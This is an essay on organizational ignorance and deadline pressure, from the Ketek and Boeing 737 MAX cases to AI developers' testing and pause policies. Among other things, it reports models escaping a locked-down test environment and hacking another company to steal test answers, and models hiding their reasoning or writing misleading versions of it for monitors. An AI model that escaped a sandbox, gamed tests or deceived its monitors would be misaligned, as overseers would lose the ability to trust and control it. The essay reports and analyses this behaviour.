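A regulator also depends on the companies it supervises. The FDA asked for Study 3014, but Aventis designed it, paid the doctors and hired the monitor. One FDA official complained of a "cultural" problem at Aventis that had recurred throughout the application and that "we've just had to work around". The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Ketek* blames FDA managers for valuing relations with drug makers over patient safety. That may be too harsh, since the managers also had a legal review deadline to meet, but an agency that gets most of its evidence from a company will find it awkward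 to declare that company unreliable.

McGoey's work on antidepressants shows what can happen when a regulator assumes that companies will volunteer bad news. GlaxoSmithKline had trials suggesting that its antidepressant Seroxat did not work for depressed children and increased their risk of suicidal behavior. Britain's drug regulator investigated for more than four years whether the company had illegally withheld the results, then announced in 2008 that there would be no prosecution because the law had been too unclear. People had assumed that drug companies owed the regulator a duty of candor, and *Seroxat and the suppression of clinical trial data* (2009), by McGoey and the legal scholar Emily Jackson, criticized the gaps in that duty.

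GlaxoSmithKline had the results that the regulator lacked, so the company was not strategically ignorant. An unclear law spared the company a court trial and let the regulator explain its failure to act by pointing to the law rather than its own judgment.

Secrecy can be expensive for a company, however. *Pharmaceutical Controversies and the Performative Value of Uncertainty* (McGoey, 2009) describes how Merck faced almost 30,000 lawsuits over the painkiller Vioxx after withdrawing it in 2004. In many of them, the plaintiffs accused Merck of concealing the drug's dangers. This risk gives companies a reason not to run studies that might reveal dangers, since they cannot conceal results they don't have.

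### Safety studies that companies promise and don't finish

Regulators often approve a drug on the condition that its maker study it further. In *The Fate of FDA Postapproval Studies* (2017), Woloshin, Schwartz and colleagues followed 614 such studies from 2009 and 2010. Five to six years later, companies had completed 54% of them, 25% were still running or delayed, and 20% had not started.

Aventis enrolled 24,000 people in under four months when it needed the results to get Ketek approved. Once a drug is on sale, its maker has much less to gain from a study, because a good result may do little for sales and a bad one could end them. Studies at that stage can also be delayed for innocent reasons, since patients who can already get a drug from their doctor have less reason to join a trial of it. But the contrast suggests that a regulator's power over what a company finds out is greatest before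 approval.

The hurry to satisfy the FDA also helps explain why Study 3014 was so bad. When a regulator requires a trial, the company has a strong reason to complete it but a much weaker reason to check that the results are true.

### When a doctor's ignorance is a fault

Doctors wrote millions of prescriptions for Ketek, and most had no realistic way of knowing about the fraud. Reading the journals would not have helped much. *Dead Bugs Don't Mutate*, a review written while the FDA was still considering the drug, described Ketek's side effects as seemingly similar to those of an established antibiotic, citing experience in Germany and the safety data given to the FDA. Aventis never published Study 3014, but a review in the New England Journal of Medicine cited it, according to Health Care Renewal's *A Catastrophic Failure* (2008).

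Michael Burgess, a congressman who had practiced medicine for over 20 years, told the House hearing that he had relied on the federal approval process to keep his patients safe. The law generally allows doctors to do this. Courts judge doctors by what competent colleagues would have done, so a doctor is rarely negligent for not knowing what nobody in the profession had been told. American courts also usually expect a drug's maker to warn the doctor, who then advises the patient, so a doctor who received no warning can blame the maker.

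That protection largely disappears once the warning is on the label. A doctor who prescribed Ketek for a sinus infection after the FDA had withdrawn that use could hardly claim ignorance, since keeping up with such changes is part of the job. Following professional custom does not always excuse a failure to look, either. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), Washington's supreme court held eye doctors negligent for not giving a patient in her early thirties a simple, cheap glaucoma test, even though the profession did not routinely test people that young.

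Doctors who run trials are in a different position because they produce the evidence. Study 3014 let them decide for themselves who had a qualifying infection, and paying them $400 a patient gave them a financial reason not to examine anyone too closely. Good clinical practice requires doctors to document each diagnosis and each patient's consent, which makes this kind of ignorance a fault. The FDA caught Kirkman-Campbell through those records.

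### Which half of the bargain AI has

Doctors can prescribe a drug that nobody can fully explain, as they did for decades with aspirin, but since 1962 American law has required makers of new drugs to show in well-controlled trials that the drugs work. AI developers may also sell models whose internals they don't understand, but no American law makes them run a controlled trial first. They run many tests, but they mostly choose the tests themselves, and these seldom compare people who use a model with similar people who don't, which is the comparison that matters for questions such as whether companion apps make people lonelier.

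We would also learn less from controlled trials of a frontier model than from trials of a drug. The FDA approved Ketek for three infections and could later withdraw approval for two of them. A general-purpose model has no such list of uses, and people find new ones after its release. Understanding the internals is therefore more valuable for AI than for antibiotics, because it might help us predict behavior in situations that nobody has tested.

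AI developers can test for rare failures far more cheaply than drug makers can. A tester needs about 300,000 trials to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that happens once in 100,000 uses. Nobody would recruit 300,000 patients for an antibiotic trial, but a developer can run a model that many times. The result is only useful if the test conversations resemble real ones.

Strict testing also has drawbacks. After Ketek and another antibiotic turned out to damage the liver, regulators tightened their requirements. *Current economic and regulatory challenges in developing antibiotics for Gram-negative bacteria* reports that this has made trials larger and more expensive, and that many people blame regulatory hurdles for the shortage of new antibiotics. Similar requirements for AI would probably delay some useful products and favor the companies that could afford the trials.

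AI regulators depend on developers for evidence at least as much as the FDA depends on drug makers. Under the California and New York laws, developers produce most of the evidence the states will see. Neither state requires developers to get approval before releasing a model, so officials can't withhold approval to get answers, which is the FDA's best means of getting them. But officials also have no past approval to defend, so a California regulator that finds a dangerous model today exposes the developer's mistake, not its own.

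Licensing AI models would therefore give developers a stronger reason to test them, but it would also give the regulator a new reason not to revisit its decisions. The FDA's experience with Ketek suggests a way to limit that problem. Its inspectors and criminal investigators, who had no part in deciding whether to approve the drug, pressed for more scrutiny, while the managers responsible for the decision presented the trial to the advisers. An AI licensing agency could likewise separate the people who investigate models from those who approve them, and let the investigators publish their findings.

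## How deadlines and competition crowd out understanding

A regulator can order a safety study, but someone still has to find the time to do it well. Many organizations neglect research on their own products because everyone is busy. If the research delays a release or causes a missed target, people see that immediately. The benefit comes later and often goes unnoticed because it is an accident that didn't happen.

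### The capability trap

Nelson Repenning and John Sterman, management researchers at MIT, spent a decade studying why companies give up improvement methods that work. *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems That Never Happened* (2001) explains this with a model of how people divide their time, drawing on more than a dozen case studies in industries from cars to oil.

In the model, a team's output depends on how many hours it works and on its capability, meaning how much it produces in an hour. Working longer raises output immediately, but only while people keep it up. Finding out why things go wrong and fixing the causes raises capability, which makes every later hour more productive. These improvements take months for a simple process and can take years for something like product development. Capability also declines if nobody maintains it, because machines wear out and designs become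 obsolete.

If managers raise the target, people first skip breaks and stay late. When they run out of spare hours, they take time from training, maintenance and research. Output rises again, because capability takes a while to decline. Once it does decline, the team misses its target, managers push harder, and even less time is left for finding out what is wrong. Repenning and Sterman call this the "capability trap". The loop can also run the other way, since a more capable team meets its targets with time to spare and can use that time to improve further. But to become more capable, the team has to accept lower output at first.

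A hypothetical example shows why the trap is hard to notice. Suppose a team works 40 hours a week and spends 8 of them investigating why its product fails, which is just enough to keep its capability steady. If it stops investigating, its output immediately rises by 25%, but its capability then falls by 3% a month. Monthly output stays above the old level for eight months, and total output since the change stays ahead for sixteen. A manager who looks at the total after a year will conclude that the decision worked.

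Managers may also misread where the extra output came from. In Repenning and Sterman's example, pressure produces six more hours of work per person each week, two from less idling and four from cutting training and improvement. Managers see the six hours but not the cuts, so they think their staff had been slacking three times as much as they really had. Staff make this worse by hiding problems. Engineers at one company called their weekly progress meeting the "liars' club" because everyone hid known defects and hoped a colleague would have to admit to a delay first.

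The chemical company Du Pont found in 1991 that it spent 10–30% more on maintenance, relative to the value of its plants, than the industry's leaders did. Yet its plants were available to run 10–15% less of the time, because mechanics were too busy repairing breakdowns to prevent them. A team there turned a model of this problem into a game in which employees ran a simulated plant and saw costs rise before they fell. By the end of 1993, maintenance costs had fallen by an average of 20% at the plants that joined the program and risen by 7% at 23 comparable plants that didn't. The plants that joined may have had better managers to begin with, so the game probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

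A BP oil refinery in Lima, Ohio, adopted the same program in 1994. Maintenance costs rose by 30% in the first six months, but by 1998 its pumps were running for 58 months between failures instead of 12. One team spent two weeks and $5,000 to stop the refinery from burning off butane, saving $1.5 million a year. Its members had known about the problem and how to solve it for eight years.

The butane case is good evidence that daily work can crowd out even a very profitable project, but that team lacked time rather than understanding. A more relevant example comes from a manager at an electronics plant, who said that workers often found a fault only after making many defective parts, and by then they were too far behind schedule to work out the cause.

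### Two companies and a month of study

Managers fall into the capability trap because they misjudge what they are giving up, which is why a game could help. Competition can cause the same neglect even if everyone judges that loss correctly.

Suppose two AI companies have each finished a model and could spend a month studying it before release. The market is worth $100 million, and they split it equally if they release together. If one releases a month earlier, it gets $70 million and the other gets $30 million. A company that skips the study expects to lose $15 million from failures the study would have caught. The table shows what one company earns, in millions of dollars.

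| | Rival studies | Rival skips the study |
|---|---|---|
| Company studies | 50 | 30 |
| Company skips the study | 55 | 35 |

The company earns $5 million more by skipping the study, whatever the rival does. The rival is in the same position, so both skip it and earn $35 million each. They would have earned $50 million each if both had done the study.

Both companies in this example would welcome the findings if the study took no time, so protecting them from lawsuits over what they find would not help. They would both do the study if the head start were worth less than the $15 million that the study saves. If a faster method cut the study to a week, for instance, the head start might be worth $5 million instead of $20 million. A law requiring both companies to do the study would remove the head start altogether. The companies could also agree to wait, but each would need a way to check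 that the other was keeping its word, and competition authorities might object to rivals agreeing to delay their products.

The figures leave out customers who would pay more for a model that someone had studied, and such customers would make skipping the study less attractive. They also leave out harm to people outside the two companies. If some of those people are harmed and can't get compensation, society loses more than the companies do.

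### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing developed the 737 MAX under pressure from a rival, the Airbus A320neo. The MAX was an update of a 1960s design, with larger engines that changed how it handled. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down automatically in certain conditions. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle at which the plane met the oncoming air. False readings from that sensor triggered MCAS repeatedly on two flights, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019. Both crashed, killing all 346 people on board.

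*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure after an 18-month investigation, describes the pressure to keep to schedule. Senior managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room, and the head of the program called it an "excitement generator". In 2012, Boeing saved money by cutting 2,000 hours from repeat testing of the plane's electronics, and it considered cutting 8,000 hours of work in an engineering simulator. Those hours might not have exposed the problem with MCAS.

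Pilot training was a more specific source of pressure. Under a 2011 contract, Boeing had to take at least $1 million off the price of each plane it delivered to Southwest Airlines if the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) required simulator training for pilots moving from the previous 737. Southwest eventually had 200 planes on order and options on 191 more, so the requirement could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million. In 2013, Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it a new function might have "a greater certification and training impact".

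The problem went beyond a shortage of time, because the contract effectively made Boeing pay if it found that pilots needed practice in a simulator. Wagner found a similar penalty for knowledge in liability law, but Boeing had agreed to this one.

The design assumed that pilots would respond quickly if MCAS activated by mistake. Federal guidance allows four seconds. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing recorded this in at least six internal documents, but the committee found no evidence that it told the FAA. Boeing said it was not required to. Because Boeing had the result, this part of the case shows secrecy rather than a lack of understanding.

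Other parts do look like neglected research. In March 2016, Boeing gave MCAS more power, letting it move the plane's horizontal stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees instead of 0.6 and activate at lower speeds. According to the committee's staff, Boeing did not then redo its analysis of what would happen if something failed. Boeing had also never tested how pilots would cope with all the alarms that might sound at once, Aerospace America reported. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, recommended such tests in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). The NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said that neither crew had responded as Boeing and its regulator had expected.

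Some of Boeing's engineers had asked the right questions. In December 2015, one asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016, another asked what would happen if the sensor was faulty, and a colleague wrongly replied that MCAS would shut down immediately. A third asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue. The colleague who answered didn't think so, but added that a pilot trying to counteract the software could end up with the plane badly out of trim, which is roughly what happened in both crashes.

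Boeing could have answered these questions at reasonable cost. It had already built a version of MCAS for a military tanker that used at least two sensors and moved the stabilizer only once per activation. But Michael Teal, the chief project engineer who approved the 2016 redesign of the 737 MAX's software, told the committee's staff that he hadn't known the MAX's version used one sensor or could activate repeatedly. After the plane's first flight that year, Boeing gave him stock options for keeping to the schedule.

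Boeing told the committee that it had repeatedly informed the FAA of the changes to MCAS and that FAA staff had watched the new version in test flights. Responding to a government timeline of the case, two senior Republicans on the committee said that the FAA had followed its process and that its assumptions should be re-examined, according to Air Freight News' *Ranking members Graves & Graves statement* (2020). They may well be right about the process, but following it did not lead anyone to check those assumptions before the plane carried passengers.

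### Less time to test AI models

AI developers don't need certification before releasing a model, so they mostly set their own test schedules. OpenAI said it spent six months making GPT-4 safer before releasing it in March 2023.

OpenAI gave the next major version much less time. In July 2024, the Washington Post reported that some of the company's safety staff had felt pressured to rush a new set of tests so that GPT-4o could launch that May. The article, which the Sun Journal reprinted, cited three people familiar with the matter and said the company had invited employees to a launch party before testing began. The tests took one week, according to Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week*, and a member of the team responsible for them agreed the timing was "squeezed". "We basically failed at the process," said another source, quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly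 "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*. OpenAI admitted that the launch had been stressful for its safety team but denied cutting corners, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI reportedly sent RSVPs for GPT-4o's launch party even before testing began*.

This is the launch at issue in *Raine*. But the rushed tests were meant to catch catastrophic harms, such as help with biological weapons. Spending more time on them might not have revealed how the model behaved in long conversations with a suicidal teenager.

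In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups just days to test some models, compared with several months in the past. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them, and that it tested its models thoroughly for catastrophic risks. Automated tests are fast, so this is a reasonable answer in part, but it is less convincing for problems that nobody has thought to write a test for. Someone who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that testers found some of its dangerous capabilities only after two months.

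### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Frontier developers have written policies on when they will hold a model back, and some now make exceptions for competition. OpenAI added to its policy in April 2025 that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a promise to pause training whenever its safety measures fell behind its models. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that it made little sense for the company to bind itself alone while competitors raced ahead. The new policy still provides for a delay, but in narrower circumstances.

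Anthropic's reasoning matches the two-company example, in which the company that studies alone earns the least. Anthropic also argues on safety grounds that a pause by a careful developer would give the lead to less careful ones. This could be true, but it is hard to test, and every developer can say it about the others. The change also had some benefit for understanding, since the revised policy committed Anthropic to publishing regular risk reports.

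A written promise to pause development may not lead to a pause. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a locked-down test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to steal the answers to a test. Outside experts told Fortune (2026) that the models may have crossed a threshold at which OpenAI's own policy was supposed to require a pause in their development.

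By October, Anthropic was warning investors in its share-offering documents that its models might advance faster than its safety measures. The capability trap would predict this, but the warning is weak evidence for it because companies must list their risks in these documents. The share sale itself may matter more than the warning, since shareholders can see a late release in the next quarter's revenue but may never hear about a study the company didn't do.

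### When developers have waited

AI companies sometimes hold a model back. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November and became far better known, so waiting probably hurt Anthropic commercially.

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI said it was delaying a model called Astra because hackers might use it to overwhelm human defenders, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Anthropic, which had just disclosed that its models had broken into outside systems, said it had stopped testing its AI on cybersecurity problems.

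Both companies made a sacrifice for safety, but neither clearly did so to gain time to understand its model. OpenAI said it was worried about misuse, which it could act on without learning anything new about Astra. Anthropic suspended a kind of test that had itself become dangerous. That was probably sensible, but during the suspension the company was learning less about how well its models can hack. It is harder to find a developer that has stopped training a model in order to investigate it.

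### How product teams set priorities

Most people who build AI products work far from these decisions. For *The Perils of Agency* (2026), Lee, He and colleagues interviewed 35 IBM developers who build AI agents for jobs such as customer support. Each developer ranked five risks to their own product and explained the order. They prioritized risks that threatened the agent's performance, its adoption by users or its compliance with regulations, and paid less attention to broader effects such as lost jobs.

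Twenty-two of the 35 developers said that the engineering effort safeguards require held back work on risks. Twelve said that safeguards could make the agent less useful, 10 mentioned competing business priorities, and 9 mentioned time pressure. One developer said that with limited engineering capacity, the team "prioritized other functionalities first". Deadlines were therefore only part of the problem, and a later release date would not have reduced the work of maintaining safeguards.

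Some answers suggest that commercial pressure can also encourage developers to understand their systems. One developer gave high priority to tracing an agent's actions, because a team that can't reproduce a bad output will struggle to fix it. Another ranked leaks of confidential data highly because nobody fully understood how to prevent them. Ten developers had trouble assessing risks for reasons unrelated to the schedule, such as having too few realistic examples to test on.

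The developers all worked at one company and already had experience dealing with risks, so teams elsewhere may well do less. Lee and colleagues also relied on interviews, and a developer who never mentioned deadlines may still have faced them.

### What happens to the study of internals

Nearly all of this evidence concerns tests of how a model behaves. Deadlines affect those tests directly because they take place between the end of training and the release. Interpretability research seldom holds up a release, so a company can skip it without changing the schedule or continue it after the release. It is more likely to suffer from competition for researchers and computing power than from deadlines.

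In 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a new team working on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The team's plans included interpretability. OpenAI never delivered the promised share, according to sources in Fortune's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024). It disbanded the team in 2024 after the team's leaders resigned. The computing power was for all of the team's work, so it's unclear from the report how much interpretability research OpenAI would have done if it had kept its promise.

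According to Lindsey, Anthropic's interpretability team turned away from explaining whole models mainly to help with current safety work. This is like a factory moving its mechanics from maintenance to repairing breakdowns. The decision could still be right, especially if the ambitious research was progressing slowly. Repenning and Sterman observed that managers who put off improvement work during a crisis usually did not return to it afterwards. Researchers at AI companies may find it at least as hard to go back, because the next model is always close to release.

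## How organizations stay ignorant when nobody decides to

People sometimes avoid a fact they could learn in a second, so lack of time can't explain every failure to look. Behavioral economists have studied this in the laboratory since the 2000s, mostly with one simple game about money.

### Choosing not to look

In *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (2007), Dana, Weber and Kuang asked people to choose between option A, which paid the chooser $6, and option B, which paid $5. In the basic game, a second player got $1 under A and $5 under B, so picking B cost the chooser one dollar and gave the other player four more. When choosers could see all the payments, 74% picked B.

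Another group of choosers saw only their own payments. A coin flip had decided whether the other player's payments were the same as in the basic game or reversed, and choosers could find out for free by clicking a button. *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) reports that 44% didn't click. Among those who were actually playing the basic game, only 37% picked B. This suggests that when people could avoid knowing the consequences, about half of those who would otherwise have been generous chose selfishly.

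A player who doesn't look has a decent excuse, and a company that skips a test has much the same one. Without looking, the player knows only that both options give the other player $3 on average, so taking the extra dollar seems to hurt nobody. A player who looked and then chose the best option for the other player would earn 50 cents less on average, and the other player would get $5 instead of $3.

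*Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Larson and Capra, 2009) tested whether some people might stay ignorant just because they couldn't be bothered to click a button. The experiment replaced the button with two folders, so that looking and not looking took the same effort, and the experimenters couldn't tell who had chosen which. Still, 53% of choosers opened the folder that kept them ignorant, and the share of generous choices fell from 78% to 22%. There were only 54 students, half of them choosers, so each percentage is based on a handful of people.

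The effect looks smaller in larger samples. *Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) combined results from 6,531 participants. Of these, 40% avoided the information, and altruistic choices fell by 15.6 percentage points, less than half the drop in the original experiment. The share who stayed ignorant ranged from 16% to 73% across the 14 studies that Grossman and Hua compared. In one of those studies, it fell sharply when the information was shown by default and people had to choose to hide it.

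Some of these people probably just weren't paying attention, but inattention wouldn't explain why participants readily click the button when ignorance no longer gives them an excuse to be selfish.

### The Challenger launch

The people in these experiments decided alone and knew there was something to find out. In a large organization, a warning can lose its force without anyone trying to avoid it.

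On January 28, 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. Rubber seals in one of its booster rockets had failed in the cold. Engineers at NASA and at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had known for years that hot gas sometimes damaged these seals. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan tried to explain why the launches continued.

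Vaughan found that whenever engineers discovered damage, they analyzed it, decided that the joint still had enough of a safety margin, and recorded the risk as acceptable. They then judged the next, slightly worse case against the damage they had already accepted. She called this the "normalization of deviance" and rejected the popular explanation that managers had knowingly risked the crew's lives to keep to the schedule.

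The division of work made the problem with the seals harder to notice. Before each flight, the engineers who understood the seals best reported to managers, and their reports went up through several levels of review. At each higher level, people knew less about the joint and had more other parts to consider. A page of worries about a seal might have reached the top as one line stating that the risk was acceptable.

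A warning can get lost on its way up an organization even if everyone is fairly conscientious. If each of five levels passes on 70% of the serious warnings it receives, only 17% reach the top. A second, independent route with five levels would raise this to 31%, while a direct route with only one level would raise it to at least 70%.

The night before the Challenger launch, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying below 53°F, the temperature on the coldest flight so far. NASA managers challenged their evidence, which looked mixed because seals had been damaged on both that flight and one of the warmest. Thiokol's managers then overruled the engineers. The senior NASA officials who gave the final approval never heard about the argument.

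The evidence would have looked much clearer if someone had included the flights without damage. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above. The engineers had these figures and could have compared them in an hour or two. In Vaughan's account, nobody avoided the comparison on purpose. The commission was harder on Thiokol's managers, concluding that they had reversed their advice to please a major customer. That would be a selfish reason to overrule a warning, but it doesn't explain why nobody had made the comparison.

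### Willful ignorance without a plan

Employees who half suspect a problem and leave it alone fall between the chooser who won't click and the engineer who never thinks of the right comparison. Alvesson, Einola and Schaefer (2022) try to explain these employees' behavior in *Dynamics of wilful ignorance in organizations*, a theoretical paper that draws on earlier research and their own experience of working in organizations.

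How much someone wants not to know something is separate from how hard it would be to find out. Before the 2008 financial crisis, for example, a junior trader selling risky mortgage securities might have been willing to learn about them but found the mathematics too difficult. A senior partner could have found out easily but might have preferred not to. Better training would help the trader but wouldn't make the partner want to know.

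Alvesson and colleagues trace this ignorance to the conventions of an industry or profession, the organization's own norms, personal motives, and poor access to information. People who ask awkward questions get a reputation as complainers, and the division of labor lets everyone assume a problem is somebody else's job. An employee who never confirms a suspicion can avoid feeling guilty about doing nothing.

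Their main example is Tristan Harris, who worked at Google from 2011 to 2015. Harris made a presentation arguing that the company had a moral responsibility for how its products affected people's attention, and sent it to 15 or 20 colleagues. Later that day about 400 people had it open at once, and he learned that Larry Page, then the chief executive, had heard about it in three meetings, but nothing happened as a result.

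Alvesson and colleagues suggest that employees took their leaders' silence as a sign to drop the subject, though they admit this is speculative. They also deliberately leave Google's profit motive out of their analysis, so the example can't show that norms mattered more than money.

### Five years of warnings at Karolinska

*Juggling Ambiguity in Sustained Ignoring Work* (Essén and Alvesson, 2026) provides much better evidence. It is a case study of the Karolinska Institute, a leading Swedish medical university, and its hospital, which hired the surgeon Paolo Macchiarini in November 2010. He was famous for replacing damaged windpipes with plastic ones. Managers dismissed warnings about him until 2015, and Karolinska fired him in 2016 after critical press and television coverage. A Swedish appeals court convicted him of gross assault on three patients in 2023. The study is based on 5,793 pages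 of documents, 23 interviews and 44 recordings of court testimony.

The early warnings about Macchiarini were informal. Four of his five referees had doubts, including about his "questionable moral compass". The recruiters then asked the mayor of Tuscany, a known admirer, who praised him. When four employees reported that his patients were suffering extreme complications, managers treated the employees as timid people who couldn't appreciate a genius. Two professors told some of these critics that the matter was "too advanced for us to understand".

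From 2014, the critics submitted formal reports, one of them 400 pages long. Calling Macchiarini a genius was no longer enough, so managers divided the problem into parts. The institute's ethics committee decided that one complaint concerned the philosophy of science rather than research ethics, and the institute's head took no action on it. He later ordered an external review, which found research misconduct, but he cleared Macchiarini anyway, partly on the grounds that the patients had been dying and had no other treatment. Several medical specialists later disputed that claim in court.

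Essén and Alvesson call the managers' method "ambiguity-juggling". The managers treated some doubtful things as certain, such as Macchiarini's talent or the limits of their responsibilities. They treated other things as impossible to know, such as whether the operations worked or what would happen if anyone investigated. They also looked for a little information so they could justify not looking for more.

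Waiting made it harder to change course. One employee said that the more time passed, the worse it would be to discover that they had neglected a real risk. A drug regulator has a similar problem after approving a drug.

By the end, many people at Karolinska knew about the warnings, but this didn't necessarily make it more likely that anyone would act. Game theorists model this as the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose that *n* employees all want someone to speak up. Each gains *b* if the problem is exposed, and whoever speaks up loses *c*. If they all behave alike and each hopes that somebody else will do it, the chance that nobody speaks up is (*c*/*b*)^(*n*/(*n* − 1)). If *c* is half of *b*, this chance is 25% with two employees and 46% with ten.

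According to Essén and Alvesson, the managers had no explicit plan to stay ignorant, and one told them "I had no idea what to do". But the managers also wanted to protect a possible breakthrough and Karolinska's reputation, so Essén and Alvesson describe their behavior as both reactive and strategic. Most of the interviews took place years later, when some of those involved feared becoming scapegoats and so had good reason to say they had been confused rather than calculating.

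### Strategy or structure

McGoey stresses the advantages that ignorance brings to powerful people and institutions, while Vaughan and Alvesson stress structure and habit. *Organised ignorance* (Knudsen, Pors and Bakken, 2023) takes the second view further, describing ignorance as emerging from the daily dealings of people who may want quite different things. One study it introduces concerns an AI project at a public agency for the unemployed. The managers did not know how the algorithm worked. They imagined highly motivated job seekers and expert caseworkers who would use it well, and they ignored obvious objections, though it is hard to see who gained from this.

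The two sides partly discuss different cases. Alvesson and colleagues exclude fraud and the calculated use of ignorance, which are close to the center of McGoey's work. Both explanations can also be true of one organization. For example, an executive who did not design the reporting system that keeps bad news away may still have little reason to fix it.

Checking whether good news also gets lost can help distinguish a clumsy reporting system from people with something to protect. A clumsy system should lose both good and bad news, while people with something to protect will mostly lose bad news. Karolinska's recruiters sought praise after they received criticism, which suggests they had something to protect.

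An organization can stay ignorant even after its people change. Karolinska got a new head in 2013 and the dismissals continued, so they weren't one person's scheme, though the new head had the same reputation to protect. After Challenger, NASA redesigned the joint and replaced several managers. In 2003 it lost another shuttle, Columbia, because foam had damaged the wing during launch. Foam had hit shuttles on many earlier flights, and managers had come to regard it as a maintenance problem. They turned down engineers' requests for pictures of the wing in orbit. The investigators, whom Vaughan advised, found organizational causes much like those of 1986.

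This is fairly strong evidence for a structural explanation at NASA. The severe harm both accidents did to the agency is weaker evidence than it seems, because people can neglect a risk for selfish reasons and then get unlucky.

The remedies differ as well. If organizations benefit from ignorance, lawmakers can penalize it, but a new reporting channel may achieve little because executives who don't want bad news can ignore it. If the problem is structural, the channel could help a lot and punishment could make things worse. Karolinska's managers were already afraid that someone would ask why they hadn't spoken up earlier, and heavier penalties would have given them more to fear. Making one person responsible for considering all the warnings together would probably have been better.

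### What company boards have to hear about

American corporate law already has a partly structural remedy. Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, requires directors to make a good-faith effort to set up a system that brings the company's central risks to the board, and then to pay attention to it. The rule comes from the *Caremark* case of 1996.

*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) shows how a board can stay ignorant without deciding to. Ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. Managers had received reports of contamination for years, but the board had no food safety committee and no regular process for discussing the subject. Delaware's Supreme Court let a shareholder's suit against the directors go ahead. In 2021 a judge also allowed a suit against Boeing's directors over the 737 MAX to proceed.

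The board's duty, unlike the doctrine of willful blindness, applies even if the directors suspect nothing, so "nobody told us" is a poor defense for a board that never set up a way to be told. But shareholders have to prove bad faith, which is difficult, and a board with a mediocre reporting system usually avoids liability. Any damages go to the company, not to the people it harmed. A reporting system can also fail, as NASA's elaborate flight reviews did.

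Anthropic and OpenAI are both Delaware companies, and safety is a central risk for both, so their directors would find it hard to argue that they didn't need regular reports on it. The law does much less to ensure that those reports are any good.

### Doubts inside OpenAI and Anthropic

AI developers often separate their safety teams from their product teams. People who didn't build a model can judge it more freely, but product teams may then treat risk as somebody else's job. A safety team's findings also matter only if they reach someone who can delay a release. Even then, a better reporting system wouldn't help if leaders overrule the warnings they receive, as the plaintiffs in the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits allege OpenAI's leaders did with a warning from safety staff.

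Some employees have given up on persuading their companies from inside. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called its culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. The public learns something from departures like these and Harris's from Google, but the companies lose people who were willing to raise problems internally.

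*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios in November, draws on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believe the most powerful internal models can be safely released. Some think the companies should stop training new ones. Several employees said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and researchers feared that executives would put profits first.

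OpenAI told Axios it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company may hold back even when this costs it money. The spokesperson added that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow for more security. After Anthropic's stock market debut, Amodei said the company wouldn't speed up training and deployment until it had enough confidence in its models' safety, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *AI safety concerns spark researcher-management rift over model risks* (2026).

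Two dozen anonymous sources can't tell us how common these doubts are, and worried employees are probably more likely to talk to a reporter. Unlike Karolinska's leaders, the companies' leaders publicly say much of what their critics say. Anthropic's alignment lead wrote in September that development "is quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe", and Sam Altman praised a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist for industry-wide limits. So the executives must know about the danger in general terms.

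They may still know too little about a particular model. Some of Mills's sources said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them, which makes some of the ignorance hard to remove. Judging by Karolinska, managers may come to treat answerable questions about a model as hopeless too.

### Whether AI models look before they act

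AI models now do much of the work at these companies, so it also matters whether the models look for problems. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model had to decide whether to deploy a system in a field such as healthcare or cybersecurity, and could first inspect evidence about its safety. A successful deployment earned 100 points, a failure after launch lost 150, and cancelling earned nothing. Inspecting the evidence deducted between 0 and 60 points in most scenarios.

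Opus 4.8 inspected the evidence 96% of the time, Sonnet 4.6 72%, GPT-5.5 68% and o3 48%. The models inspected it much more often when the possible harm was severe. For o3, the rate rose from 15% for negligible harm to 89% for severe. But raising the chance of a problem from 10% to 70% increased the inspection rate by at most 21 percentage points.

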